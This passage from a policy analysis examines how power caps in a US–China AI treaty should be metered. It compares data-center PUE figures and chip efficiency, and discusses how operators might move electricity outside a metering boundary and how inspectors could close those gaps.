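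An operator could also reduce the peak itself by spraying water on the dry coolers only during the hottest hours. Removing 83 MW of heat by evaporation would take about 125 cubic meters of water an hour, or 12,500 cubic meters over 100 hours. Evaporating water year-round would use almost ninety times as much. Alternatively, the operator could chill a large tank of water at night, when chillers are more efficient, and draw on it in the afternoon. Both measures lower the peak-hour ratio considerably but barely change the annual PUE.

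Using the annual PUE to estimate computing power from a facility's meter reading would be wrong on hot and cold days, as it was for the Shanghai data center. If that site drew 100 MW in its hottest hour, the inspector would calculate that its computing equipment was using 83 MW when it was using only 69 MW.

The climate models described above are little help in estimating the peak. They report annual averages, and Berkeley Lab's weather files describe a typical year at each station, which by design leaves out extreme heat waves. Negotiators who wanted peak-hour ratios would have to measure them on hot days or calculate them from each site's design temperature, the outdoor heat its engineers planned for.

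### A limit on power or on yearly energy

Negotiators could avoid basing the cap on the hottest hour by limiting a year's electricity instead of the power at each moment. A 100 MW load running all year uses 876,000 MWh. With that energy allowance and an annual PUE of 1.20, a site could run an average of 83 MW of computers. Cooler days could offset the extra overhead on hot ones, and ISO's annual PUE could be used without adjustment.

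However, a yearly limit does not restrict how fast a site uses its allowance. An operator could use the whole allowance in 90 days at about 406 MW, perhaps for one large training run. Few companies would buy four times as many accelerators and leave them idle for the rest of the year, but a government in a hurry might. This is a serious gap if a treaty is meant to slow the training of the most powerful models, but it matters less if the treaty is meant to limit total computing over several years.

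Existing sites complicate the conversion from megawatts to yearly energy. Smith and colleagues note that good data are scarce, but estimate that American data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request, partly because they keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. At that rate, a site with a 100 MW connection would use about 438,000 MWh a year. If a treaty turned its 100 MW into an allowance of 876,000 MWh, the operator could double its electricity use without breaking the limit. Basing the allowance on past consumption would prevent this, but it would favor operators who ran their sites closest to full capacity before the treaty.

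The parties could limit both power and yearly energy, since a modern utility meter records energy for each short interval and can supply both figures. For example, they might set the limits at 120 MW and 876,000 MWh. An operator could then run 83 MW of computers through the hottest hour, when the facility draws 1.45 times as much power as the computers, with only a very slight slowdown to stay within 120 MW. It could not draw 120 MW all year, because that would use 1.05 million MWh. In a cool month, however, it could run about 103 MW of computers with the compressors off, so the extra power allowed for hot days would also permit a burst of computing in winter.

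## How much computing equal caps give Chinese and American sites

If China and the United States accepted equal facility caps, the country whose sites had less overhead could run more computers. Published PUE figures make it hard to tell which country that would be. Depending on the figure used, a 100 MW cap allows about 66 to 96 MW of computing equipment. For new AI sites, the difference between the two countries is probably below 10%, which is small compared with the gap between their chips.

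### What operators report to Uptime Institute

Uptime Institute has asked operators for their annual average PUE since 2007, when the average answer was 2.50. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the average was 1.52, based on 644 answers. Most of the improvement came before 2014, when operators made cheap changes such as separating hot and cold air. Progress since then has depended mainly on new buildings, but old ones stay in use, and 27% of respondents work in a data center more than 15 years old.

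That average counts a small server room as heavily as a 100 MW campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives larger sites proportionally more weight and reports an average of 1.36. Under a 100 MW facility cap, a site with a PUE of 1.52 could run 66 MW of computing equipment, and one with a PUE of 1.36 could run 74 MW. The weighted figure is the better guide because a treaty would cover mostly large sites.

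Dietrich and Donnellan found that 78% of Chinese sites in the 2025 survey had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 51 to 56% in North America, Europe and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. Much of this difference comes from age. About 70% of the Chinese sites were ten years old or less, compared with no more than 44% in North America and Europe. Among these newer sites, three-quarters in China and two-thirds in North America and Europe were below 1.5, so the gap shrinks from more than 20 percentage points to about 8. Roughly a third were below 1.3 in all three regions. The comparison of newer sites is more relevant to a treaty because almost all large AI campuses are new.

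Several problems make even that comparison uncertain:

- Few Chinese operators took part. Uptime Institute acknowledged this in a November 2025 note on China, which gave the share of young Chinese sites below 1.5 as 84%. Dietrich and Donnellan had put it at three-quarters a month earlier, using the same year's survey. If the group had only 30 sites, three of them would account for the whole difference.
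- The Chinese results by age look odd. Some 57% of sites between 11 and 20 years old reported a PUE below 1.3, against about a third of the newer ones. Older sites should do worse, as they do elsewhere, so chance or careless answers probably explain part of this.
- Some answers are probably estimates. Computer Weekly reported that 74% of operators in the 2025 survey collected PUE data, yet 681 of roughly 800 operators, or 85%, answered the question about their PUE.
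- The sample changes from year to year. According to Uptime Institute (2026), the share of surveyed facilities with at least 30 MW of IT capacity doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2026. Some of the improvement in the average may therefore come from a different mix of respondents.

The survey also mostly covers ordinary data centers, and Donnellan and colleagues note that dedicated AI facilities are still few. The most common rack densities averaged just over 11 kW, less than a tenth of what an NVL72 rack can draw, and 76% of facilities had no rack of 30 kW or more. Like ISO, Donnellan and colleagues consider PUE a poor basis for comparing a few different sites.

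### Official Chinese averages

Chinese authorities publish lower averages than Uptime's global one, and their figures have fallen steadily. Ye (2025) reports in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the national average was 1.48 in 2023, at the end of a three-year action plan, down from 1.54 a year earlier. Organizers of the 2025 China Computing Power Conference put it at 1.42 for the end of June 2025, according to *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. That still seems to be the latest average for all sites. *AI时代算力基础设施流体系统水能绿色发展报告* (2026), published that September by the Danish pump maker Grundfos, uses the same figure.

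China's National Data Administration has a newer figure of 1.34 for the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a news item on the site of a Chinese trade promotion body. That figure covers only the largest facilities, and large sites usually have less overhead than small ones, so the drop from 1.42 to 1.34 can't be read as half a year's progress.

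These averages are based on reports from operators, who have a reason to look efficient because PUE targets affect whether a new site gets its license. It is also unclear how many sites the averages cover. Ye counts 449 data centers in China at the end of 2023, while the national computing platform described by CCPIT monitors 1,129 facilities. Both counts may be right under their own definitions, but the two groups could have quite different PUEs.

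The averages also cover both AI sites and other data centers. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis by the research firm Rystad Energy, that AI and high-performance computing make up 39% of installed Chinese capacity in 2026. Grundfos reports that leading hub sites can keep their PUE below 1.2 and that some new liquid-cooled AI centers stay below 1.15. The company sells pumps for such cooling systems, so its examples are probably among the best.

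Operators must also state a design PUE to get approval, and may later repeat it as if they had measured it. A design PUE usually describes a site at its planned load. Grundfos puts the share of installed rack space in use across China at 71.4% in June 2026. Suppose a site has a design PUE of 1.20 at 100 MW of IT load, and half of its 20 MW of overhead is fixed while the rest scales with the load. If the IT load were 71.4 MW, the overhead would be 17.1 MW and the PUE 1.24.

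A power cap would partly correct this error. An operator under a binding cap would fill the site as far as the cap allowed, which would bring the real PUE closer to the design value. Measured averages from half-empty buildings would then overstate the overhead.

### American averages and large operators

The United States does not publish an official average PUE as China does. The nearest equivalent is the model by Smith and colleagues, which estimates 2024 averages of 1.45 for all sites and 1.145 for AI sites. A 100 MW facility cap would leave 69 MW for IT equipment at the American all-site average and 70 MW at the Chinese average of 1.42 from mid-2025. A difference this small means little, because the American figure comes from a model and describes a slightly earlier year.

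Large American operators report much lower figures for their own fleets. Google reported an average of 1.09 for 2024, and Amazon Web Services reported 1.15. Both fleets include non-AI sites, and each company chooses how to measure. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that Meta had the lowest combination of PUE and water use, followed by Amazon Web Services, which funded the work.

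Those researchers say the figures are low partly because a company that designs its own servers and buildings can choose servers that tolerate warm air or water and then build simpler cooling. A landlord has to cool whatever equipment the tenants bring, so an AI company in rented halls may have a higher PUE than Google does in the same city. Older fleets are also harder to improve, because new cooling has to fit into existing buildings.

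No comparable set of measured figures exists for American AI campuses alone. A negotiator would have to choose between the modeled annual figure of 1.145 and Epoch AI's 1.30, which allows for peak overhead. Under a 100 MW cap, the first gives an IT load of 87 MW and the second gives 77 MW.

### Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Texas, Arizona and Tennessee

China has placed part of its new data center capacity in cool regions. Horinger County, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has about 42 data centers planned or built. According to Uptime Institute, the average temperature there is about 6°C, and most sites cool with outside air and evaporating water, adding liquid cooling for dense racks. A manager at China Telecom's park in Inner Mongolia told Huanqiu that the park can use natural cooling for more than 200 days a year. Selvaraju and colleagues report about 10 GW of projects by companies including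 Huawei and ByteDance in Ulanqab, another Inner Mongolian cluster. Guizhou, in the southwest, is warmer but has mild summers.

Some of the best-known American AI campuses are in hotter places, including OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Arizona also has large data centers around Phoenix.

The table uses the earlier assumption that a dry cooler can cool water to within 10°C of the outdoor temperature. The temperatures are rounded averages for July afternoons, so a heatwave would be several degrees hotter.

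| Place | July afternoon | Coolest water from a dry cooler | Can it supply water at 45°C without compressors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | 29°C | 39°C | Yes |
| Guiyang, Guizhou | 29°C | 39°C | Yes |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 33°C | 43°C | Yes, except in hot spells |
| Abilene, Texas | 35°C | 45°C | Only just |
| Fuzhou, on China's southeast coast | 35°C | 45°C | Only just |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 41°C | 51°C | No |

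If the chips accept water at 45°C, most of these places need compressors for the liquid loop on only a few days. If the chips need water at 30°C, dry coolers alone would not be enough at any of the sites on a July afternoon. Warm-water cooling therefore reduces Inner Mongolia's advantage over Texas, although every site would still have to cool its air-cooled equipment. Phoenix could also use evaporative cooling, which works better in its dry air than in Memphis or Fuzhou.

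Water could also limit the Chinese advantage. Water stress is extremely high in Horinger, and Ye reports that Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu require better water efficiency from data centers. If Inner Mongolian authorities restricted evaporative cooling, operators would have to run more fans or compressors and the PUE would rise.

Some sites in hot Chinese regions report very low PUEs. A data center in humid Chongqing reached 1.04 by immersing servers in a liquid that boils off their heat, according to Huanqiu (2025). The National Bureau of Statistics of China published a PUE of 1.25 for the Poyang Lake AI computing center in Jiujiang. Neither account explains how the operator measured PUE or for how long. The Chongqing figure matches the best results worldwide, which Selvaraju and colleagues put at 1.04 to 1.07 and attribute to favorable climates. It may cover only the immersion-cooled hall,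 or a period of mild weather.

Data from the coast are less favorable. The Shanghai data center whose tests appear in the GB 40879 draft had an annual PUE of 1.346. In Fuzhou, a site planned for 30,000 racks combines large water-cooled chillers with heat exchangers that use cold outdoor air. Lv reports in *Current Development and related policies of energy efficiency in China's data centres* that the operator claims an overall electricity saving of more than 40%, without a stated baseline. The same slides describe two other buildings that still needed basic repairs. One leaked air through its walls, and sealing it was expected to cut the PUE by 2%. In the other, hot and cold air mixed between the racks, and enclosing the cold aisles was expected to cut the PUE by 3%.

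### A 100 MW cap on different sites

Dividing 100 MW by each figure gives the IT load that an equal facility cap would allow. These are annual ratios, so the load in the hottest hour would be lower.

| Sites | PUE | Type of figure | IT load under a 100 MW cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Chongqing immersion-cooled site | 1.04 | Press report | 96 MW |
| China: new projects at national hubs | 1.20 | Legal maximum | 83 MW |
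| China: Poyang Lake AI center | 1.25 | Press report | 80 MW |
| China: ultra-large sites, end of 2025 | 1.34 | Official average | 75 MW |
| China: Shanghai test site | 1.346 | Calculated from short tests | 74 MW |
| China: all sites, mid-2025 | 1.42 | Official average | 70 MW |
| China: all sites, 2023 | 1.48 | Official average | 68 MW |
| US: Google's fleet, 2024 | 1.09 | Company report | 92 MW |
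| US: efficient site in a cool state | 1.10 | Assumed | 91 MW |
| US: AI sites, 2024 | 1.145 | Model | 87 MW |
| US: all sites, 2024 | 1.45 | Model | 69 MW |
| World: weighted by capacity, 2026 | 1.36 | Survey | 74 MW |

Equal caps can appear to favor either country, depending on which sites are compared. A new Chinese hub site at 1.20 would get 83 MW, 13% more than the 74 MW for an American site at the capacity-weighted world average of 1.36. An American site at 1.10 would get 91 MW, 35% more than the 68 MW for a Chinese site at the 2023 average of 1.48.

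Both comparisons are unfair. The first compares a new Chinese site with a figure that includes old buildings. The second compares one of the better American sites with an outdated Chinese average that covers ordinary data centers.

In real places, too, either country's site can have more power for computing. A hub site in Inner Mongolia at the legal maximum of 1.20 would have 83 MW for computing, while a Texas campus at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.30 would have 77 MW. The Shanghai site would have 74 MW, against 91 MW for a site in cool Oregon running at 1.10. The same 1.20 ceiling applies to the Chinese hub at Shaoguan, which is in subtropical Guangdong rather than the cool north.

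The fairest comparison is between new AI sites. At the modeled American average of 1.145, a site gets 87 MW for computing, while Chinese sites at the ceilings of 1.20 and 1.25 get 83 and 80 MW. The American advantage of 5 to 9% could be smaller, because Chinese sites may do better than their ceilings and the American average is based on the assumption that cooling systems work as designed. A Chinese site at the 1.15 that Grundfos mentions would also get 87 MW.

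The spread inside China is wider than this. If its figure is right, the Chongqing site could run 29% more computing equipment than the Shanghai site under the same cap. An equal cap on every site would therefore matter more to individual operators than to the balance between the countries. If each government received a national total instead, it could give most of that power to its most efficient sites. China already steers AI training and other delay-tolerant work toward its western regions, and the 2024 action plan asked for the hub regions to host more than 60% of new computing by the end of 2025.

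Small percentages amount to a lot of hardware at national scale. With caps of 10 GW each, the American average PUE of 1.145 and the Chinese hub ceiling of 1.20 would give IT loads of 8.7 and 8.3 GW. If 70% of the IT power reached the accelerators, the 0.4 GW difference would run about 290,000 GB200s at 960 watts each.

### The gap in performance per watt

Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025 for release during 2026. It rates the chip at 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) in FP8, an 8-bit number format common in AI work. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 reaches about 5 petaflops in the same format and uses up to 1,200 watts.

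The Ascend's power use is the uncertain part of the comparison, and the example below assumes 600 watts. Each Ascend 950 would then deliver 1.7 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) per watt, compared with 4.2 for each GB200, a ratio of 2.5. The table applies these figures to the pair of sites that favored China, with 70% of IT power reaching the accelerators in both.

| | Chinese hub site | American site |
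|---|---|---|
| Facility cap | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| IT load | 83 MW | 74 MW |
| Power for accelerators | 58 MW | 51 MW |
| Accelerators at rated power | 97,000 Ascend 950s | 43,000 GB200s |
| Combined rated speed | 97 exaflops | 214 exaflops |

The Chinese site runs more than twice as many chips, but the American site's total rated speed is 2.2 times as high. Even with no overhead, the Chinese site would reach only 117 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). The American site would need a PUE of 3.0 to fall to the Chinese site's 97 exaflops, which is worse than the 2.50 average in Uptime's first survey in 2007. With the pair of sites that favored the United States, the American site's rated speed would be 3.4 times as high.

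The size of the gap depends on how much power the Ascend is assumed to draw. At 400 watts the GB200 would be 1.7 times as efficient, and at 800 watts 3.3 times. The assumed ratio of 2.5 is in line with a 2025 estimate for the previous generation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which calculated that Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips needed two to three times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's NVL72.

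Rated speed also overstates or understates real work, depending on memory, software and the network between chips. A site with 97,000 chips needs more networking than one with 43,000, so less than 70% of the Chinese site's IT power would probably reach its accelerators. But the gap is narrower for work that depends more on memory than on calculation. Nvidia's newer chips do more per watt than the GB200, so using them in the comparison would favor the American site further.

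The gap comes from the chips. A Chinese site full of GB200s would have the same performance per watt as an American one, and some Chinese companies do use Nvidia chips. American export rules therefore have a larger effect than any cooling design could on how much computing China gets under a power cap. If the United States allowed sales of better chips, a Chinese site could more than double its computing without exceeding its cap.

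Chinese efficiency rules do little about this gap. Lv notes that they focus on infrastructure and that IT equipment, which uses the most electricity, lacks standards. China has a national standard for servers, but according to Uptime Institute it excludes high-performance systems. Chinese law therefore limits an AI operator's overhead but apparently sets no minimum efficiency for its accelerators.

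Both effects can also be expressed as time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 5% difference in overhead equals a little over a month of chip progress, and the 35% difference in the most unequal pair equals about eight months. A 2.5-fold chip gap equals almost two years.

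### Whether both countries could fill their caps

A cap only limits a country that has enough chips to reach it. China has plenty of powered buildings. Selvaraju and colleagues put China's installed data center capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025 and expect 40 GW by the end of 2026. If 39% of the 40 GW serves AI and high-performance computing, those uses would account for close to 16 GW.

The chips in use probably need much less. Grundfos gives China's "intelligent computing" capacity as 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, measured in FP16, a 16-bit format. If the average Chinese accelerator delivers 1 petaflop per kilowatt in that format, about half the GB200's figure, together they need 2.2 GW. If accelerators make up the usual 70% of IT load, that load is 3.1 GW, and whole facilities need about 4 GW at a PUE of 1.30. With accelerators half as efficient, facilities would need about 8 GW.

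This estimate is rough because nobody outside the Chinese government knows the mix of chips, but it suggests that a national cap of 10 GW would not have limited China's AI computing in mid-2026. Until Chinese companies had more chips, they would gain nothing from a boundary that allowed more IT load, so the choice of boundary would matter only to the United States. A cap near 4 GW would limit both countries.

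Rystad's figure of 32 GW for China's national capacity appears to count only IT load. CCPIT gives China's total as 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, which come to a similar 34 GW at 2.5 kW each. If so, total facility capacity at a PUE of 1.42 would be about 45 GW. Negotiators who based a Chinese cap on "32 GW" would have to find out whether it meant IT load or whole-facility power.

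### Counting chips in place of megawatts

If chips matter more than overhead, a treaty could count chips instead of capping electricity. Scher and Thiergart make the main case for tracking chips. Their concern is hidden computing, but their argument also affects the choice of metering boundary.

They start from distributed training, in which several data centers train one AI model together. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but a government that wanted to break a treaty might accept an extra cost of 30%. A rule that covered only sites able to hold 100,000 chips would miss the same number of chips spread across twenty sites. They estimate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and that a state could hide that without much trouble. They count about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW, so there are plenty of existing buildings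 to use. A state also has other sources of power, such as naval reactors.

The metering boundary makes no difference to these small sites. If the 6 MW is IT load, the whole facility would draw 7.2 MW at a PUE of 1.20 and 8.9 MW at 1.48. Both are below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect data centers, and a cap on sites above 20 MW would not cover them under either boundary. Better chips make the problem worse each year by doing the same computing with less power.

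Chips are easier to track from the factory. Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than twenty plants can make advanced AI chips, and that inspectors could record each chip there and then check that it stayed where its owner had declared it. With those records, a treaty could also weight each chip by its performance, to account for the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. A limit of 200 exaflops would allow 40,000 GB200s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, however much power either site used for cooling.

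A chip count has practical weaknesses. Inspectors would need access to chip plants in China as well as Taiwan, and they would have to find chips that companies had already bought or smuggled. The parties would have to agree on a performance rating for each model, and they would argue over it as they would over a table of PUEs. A count also would not measure how heavily owners use their chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that some of these tasks are difficult and recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, with more reliance on chips.

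### Why the smaller error may still be worth correcting

The overhead error matters even when the chip gap is large, because the two multiply. In the example, a 2.5-fold chip gap became an American lead of 2.2 or 3.4 times, depending only on the PUEs. A government that accepted a lead of 2.2 times might not accept one of 3.4.

The errors also have different causes. Both governments know about the chip gap, and a Chinese negotiator could ask for a larger cap to make up for it. To equalize rated computing at a ratio of 2.5, China would need 10 GW for every 4 GW in the United States, and Washington would probably refuse. The overhead error comes from the text of the treaty, and negotiators could remove most of it without either country giving up a technological lead. They could cap IT power, or set facility caps that allow for each country's average overhead.

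The chip gap may also shrink. If Huawei caught up with Nvidia, or the United States relaxed its export rules, a 5 to 13% difference in overhead would become one of the largest remaining inequalities between the two sides. Moving the meter then would require reopening the treaty.

However, every correction imposes a burden, such as access to the computer halls or regular tests of declared PUEs. A country that gained 5% from an imperfect boundary might reasonably prefer to keep it rather than let foreign inspectors into its computer halls. Unequal facility caps are the least burdensome correction, but choosing wrongly between a PUE of 1.145 and 1.30 for American AI sites could create an error of up to 14%, larger than the difference the caps were supposed to remove.

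Accurate overhead figures would be useful even in a treaty that counted chips, because inspectors could check the count against the site's electricity use. Suppose a site declares 40,000 GB200s at 1,200 watts each. Its accelerators need 48 MW, and its total IT load is about 69 MW. If inspectors know only that the PUE is between 1.10 and 1.36, they have to accept any facility reading from 75 to 93 MW. A site with a true PUE of 1.10 could then run about 9,500 undeclared accelerators without exceeding that range. If inspectors knew the PUE was between 1.10 and 1.15, the site could hide only about 1,800.

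## How electricity can be moved across the boundary or left out

A company under a power cap benefits if its reading is lower than its real use. Under a facility cap, it can bring in energy that doesn't pass through the meter. Under an IT cap, it can arrange its equipment so that less of it counts as computing equipment. A corrected reading starts from the facility meter, so it misses any energy that bypasses that meter, and it will also be too low if the PUE is overstated.

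### Power made on site

Many American data center developers plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from natural gas, because a grid connection can take years. The industry calls this power "behind the meter" because it comes from the site's side of the utility's meter. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the data firm Cleanview, counts 59 such projects with about 90 GW of announced capacity. Only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, and 1,498 MW of that was gas turbines at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) also reports 2 GW of on-site gas power operating at data centers worldwide, with about 114 GW planned and almost 90% of the projects in the United States.

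A cap that relied on utility meters would miss this 1,498 MW, which could run about 840,000 GB200s at 960 watts each, assuming a PUE of 1.30 and 70% of IT power reaching the accelerators. This omission would favor the United States, where most of the projects are.

How much power the utility meter misses depends on the site's grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, describe several arrangements for a 1,000 MW data center. With 250 MW of its own generation, the site imports 750 MW at full load. With a larger plant and a grid connection limited to 250 MW, the utility meter can never show more than a quarter of the full load. A fully off-grid site has no utility meter. In September 2026, OpenAI was about to start operating an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT capacity and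 more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each.

An IT meter reads the same whatever the source of the power. A facility cap can avoid missing on-site power by counting generation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), the PUE standard, adds the measured output of on-site sources, including backup generators, fuel cells and solar panels, to the total. The rule also matters in China, where Li and He report that rooftop solar panels feed directly into the Dongjiang Lake data center.

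At a site like OpenAI's, inspectors could meter the few cables that carry power from the plant to the computer halls, rather than every engine, without entering the halls. They would also have to meter backup generators, because an operator at its cap could otherwise run them alongside the grid supply, at least until it ran short of fuel or reached the limits of its air permit.

Adding up the engines' rated capacity would be a poor substitute for metering their output. The Shackelford engines have a combined rating of more than 2.1 GW, but at a PUE of 1.30 the campus would need only about 1.8 GW.

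Fuel use is a useful second check. The standard doesn't require operators to measure it, but gas suppliers normally do. The engines and small turbines common at these sites turn roughly 30 to 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so a site that burns 250 MW of gas generates about 75 to 113 MW of electricity. That range is too wide for enforcing a cap, but it would show that a report of only 40 MW was too low.

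### Power plants next door

A data center can also sit beside a large power plant that serves the grid. Under "net metering", the grid operator subtracts the plant's output from the data center's consumption. Texas regulators approved such an arrangement in May 2026 for a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. When both run at full power, 339 MW flows out to the grid, so the net reading shows no consumption.

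A treaty should use the gross load, measured on the line between the plant and the data center. A useful ISO/IEC rule lets the operator of a site that exports electricity leave the exported power out of the total only if a meter records it. If the Freestone plant and data center counted as one site and nobody metered the exports, the operator would be counted as using 1,099 MW instead of 760 MW.

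American energy regulators are changing their rules on these arrangements, mainly to decide who pays for the grid. According to National Law Review's *The Future of Data Center Power* (2026), federal regulators ordered the country's largest grid operator in December 2025 to write clear rules for data centers next to power plants, and the operator later proposed limits on netting. A Senate bill, the DATA Act, would instead exempt fully off-grid suppliers from federal power law. Off-grid sites would still need state and local environmental permits. Thomas found that air permits often list the models and capacities of a site's turbines, so treaty inspectors could start with those permits.

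Off-grid power matters for finding sites as well as for metering them. Koopmanschap and Barten base power monitoring on utilities' electricity records and note that such monitoring requires the utility's cooperation. An off-grid site has no utility records.

### Batteries

A battery can lower a site's highest meter reading without reducing its computing. In its hottest hours, the example site needs 140 MW to run all its computers, so it would have to slow them to stay under a 130 MW cap. A battery that supplied 10 MW for four hours could keep the substation meter from ever showing more than 130 MW, then recharge at night, when the cooling plant uses less power.

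The battery can't raise the site's average draw above the cap, because all its energy first comes through the meter. Charged batteries could arrive by truck, but supplying 10 MW for one day would take about 60 container-sized units of 4 MWh each. Batteries are therefore a minor problem for a treaty that limits computing over months. Negotiators who wanted to limit it hour by hour could meter the supply to the halls after the battery, as an IT meter already does.

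ISO/IEC's *Impact on data centre resource metrics of electrical energy storage and export* (2019) gives rules for accounting for yearly energy. Stored energy that the site uses counts once, and storage losses count as the site's consumption. Energy that the battery sends back to the grid does not count. Under these rules, the site's own power converter measures the exports, so an operator could exaggerate them to lower its total. A treaty could limit deductions to exports recorded by the sealed meter at the substation.

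Batteries can also hide changes in power use. S&P Global lists smoothing the spiky power use of AI training among the main uses of batteries at data centers. An inspector trying to recognize training runs from minute-by-minute readings might see only steady power use.

### Cooling from another company

Suppose the example site sells its cooling plant, which uses about 20 MW, to a company next door with its own grid connection, and buys chilled water back. The substation reading falls from 130 MW to about 110 MW with the same computers running. The operator can then add computers until the site reaches the cap again, which allows an IT load of 130 / 1.10 = 118 MW, 18% more than before.

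This gets around a facility meter but not an IT meter. The ownership rules in the American moratorium bill might not prevent it, because the supplier could be an independent company.

The PUE standard closes most of this gap by multiplying the heat in the returning water by a conversion factor. The computers and electrical losses produce 110 MW of heat, so with the true factor of about 0.18, the water adds 20 MW and brings the total back to 130 MW.

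The factor is the weak point because it comes from the supplier. If the supplier claimed 0.10, the operator could run 107 MW of computers under the cap, compared with only 84 MW at the standard's default of 0.4. The default would therefore give the operator good reason to obtain a real figure. A treaty could apply the default unless inspectors had read the supplier's electricity meter themselves.

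Lake water is less of a problem because pumping it takes little electricity. ISO/IEC does not require operators to measure outside air or natural water whose supply takes no energy. If a water company pumps the water, the exemption arguably doesn't apply, but an operator might claim it anyway. Removing 110 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.6 cubic meters a second, and pumping that much water 50 meters uphill needs about 1.7 MW. Lake cooling really does lower a site's overhead, and a facility cap would reward it like any other efficient cooling.

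Selling heat to a town can also move electricity across the boundary. The electricity a data center uses to export heat, including for heat pumps on its site, counts in its total. But a district heating company could own the pumps, take the site's warm water and return it cold, doing the work of the site's chillers with electricity that the site's total leaves out. Negotiators could treat water that comes back colder than it left as bought cooling, whichever side pays for it. They should also refuse to subtract exported heat, since the electricity has already run the computers. A site that drew 130 MW and deducted 60 MW of exported heat would report only 70 MW.

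### One campus with several owners

Splitting a campus among several companies on paper can get around a cap with either kind of meter, because whole buildings may no longer be covered. If the example site's load were divided equally among seven companies, each would draw less than 19 MW, below the moratorium bill's 20 MW threshold.

The ownership clause in the U.S. Senate bill addresses the simplest way to split up a data center, since it would count seven subsidiaries of one parent as a single data center. The clause applies whether a site has one occupant or several.

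Colossus 2 is a real test case for the ownership clause. Holbrook and colleagues report that its computers are in Memphis, Tennessee, while its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on land that an xAI affiliate bought in 2025. Putting the plant there made Mississippi responsible for its air permit, and the state let the turbines run without one for up to 12 months as temporary units. Under the ownership clause, the affiliate's plant and the data center would probably count together. Even if they did not, the bill's test of peak load covers all the electricity the computers use, whoever generates it. However, the bill's definition refers to "stationary items", so a treaty should name truck-mounted generators.

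The clause is weaker when the owners are unrelated. If seven investors each owned and ran one building and a single AI company rented all seven, the bill would count the buildings together only if the AI company qualified as their operator, which the definition leaves open. Separate ownership can also have ordinary commercial reasons. At some of Oracle's Stargate sites, according to Holbrook and colleagues, the customer signs separate contracts for the data center and the power. Besides buildings with a common owner, a treaty could count together those that share a substation, a private network link or a main customer.

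Inspectors would need to know who those companies are. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), written for campaigners who want to stop or restrict data centers, recommends that states prevent developers from hiding behind shell companies and subsidiaries, and require the names of each project's developers, operators, end users and financers.

The AI Now Institute also wants states to review every project able to use 20 MW or more, even if it never connects to the grid. It points to a California bill, AB1577, that would require data centers to report every month their total energy use and on-site generation. These proposals concern local costs and pollution and don't limit computing, but they would give a treaty body much of the information that utility records lack.

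Operators would gain less from splitting up a data center under a national cap that covered every data center, because the pieces would all count toward the same total. But the problem would remain if sites below a minimum size were exempt.

### Equipment moved out of the IT figure

An operator under an IT cap can lower the IT meter's reading by moving equipment to the side that the meter doesn't measure. The whole-facility reading stays the same because the electricity still enters the site.

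Power conversion can be moved across the boundary. In most current AI racks, power supplies inside the rack convert alternating current into low-voltage direct current, and their losses count as IT load. Newer designs convert the power elsewhere in the building and deliver direct current to the rack at 800 volts. A Bloom Energy survey, described in everything PE's *Bloom Report Signals Shift to On-Site Power for AI Data Centers*, found that such designs were "moving from roadmap to reality". Bloom makes fuel cells for on-site power, so its survey is weak evidence of how fast the change is happening.

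Suppose converting alternating current to direct current loses 3% of the power. If the operator moves the converters out of the racks, a 100 MW cap measured at the racks no longer counts those 3 MW of losses, so the operator can add 3 MW of computers. Choosing a different PUE category doesn't help, because ISO/IEC puts even the earliest measuring point at the output of the direct-current supply, after the conversion. A treaty could require meters on the alternating-current side of the converters, wherever the converters are.

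Coolant pumps also count as IT load only when they are inside a rack. A coolant distribution unit, which pumps liquid through the cold plates, may sit inside a rack or in a separate cabinet that serves a whole row. If these units use 1.5% of the rack power, moving them out of the racks removes another 1.5 MW from the IT figure. Together, the two changes would allow about 4.7% more computing equipment under the same cap.

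An engineer might choose either design for good reasons, so neither change is necessarily an attempt to cheat. The parties could avoid disputes by listing equipment by function, so that every coolant pump counts the same way wherever it is located.

The standard counts servers and network equipment as overhead if they are used solely to run the power, cooling or security systems. An operator could therefore leave 5 MW of AI servers, about 38 NVL72 racks, out of the IT load by describing them as a control system for the cooling plant. This would be hard to excuse, because real building controls need very little power. For the same reason, a treaty could drop the exemption and count every computer as IT load. Inspectors would still have to find any racks that the operator had connected to cooling circuits.

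### Mixed-use buildings

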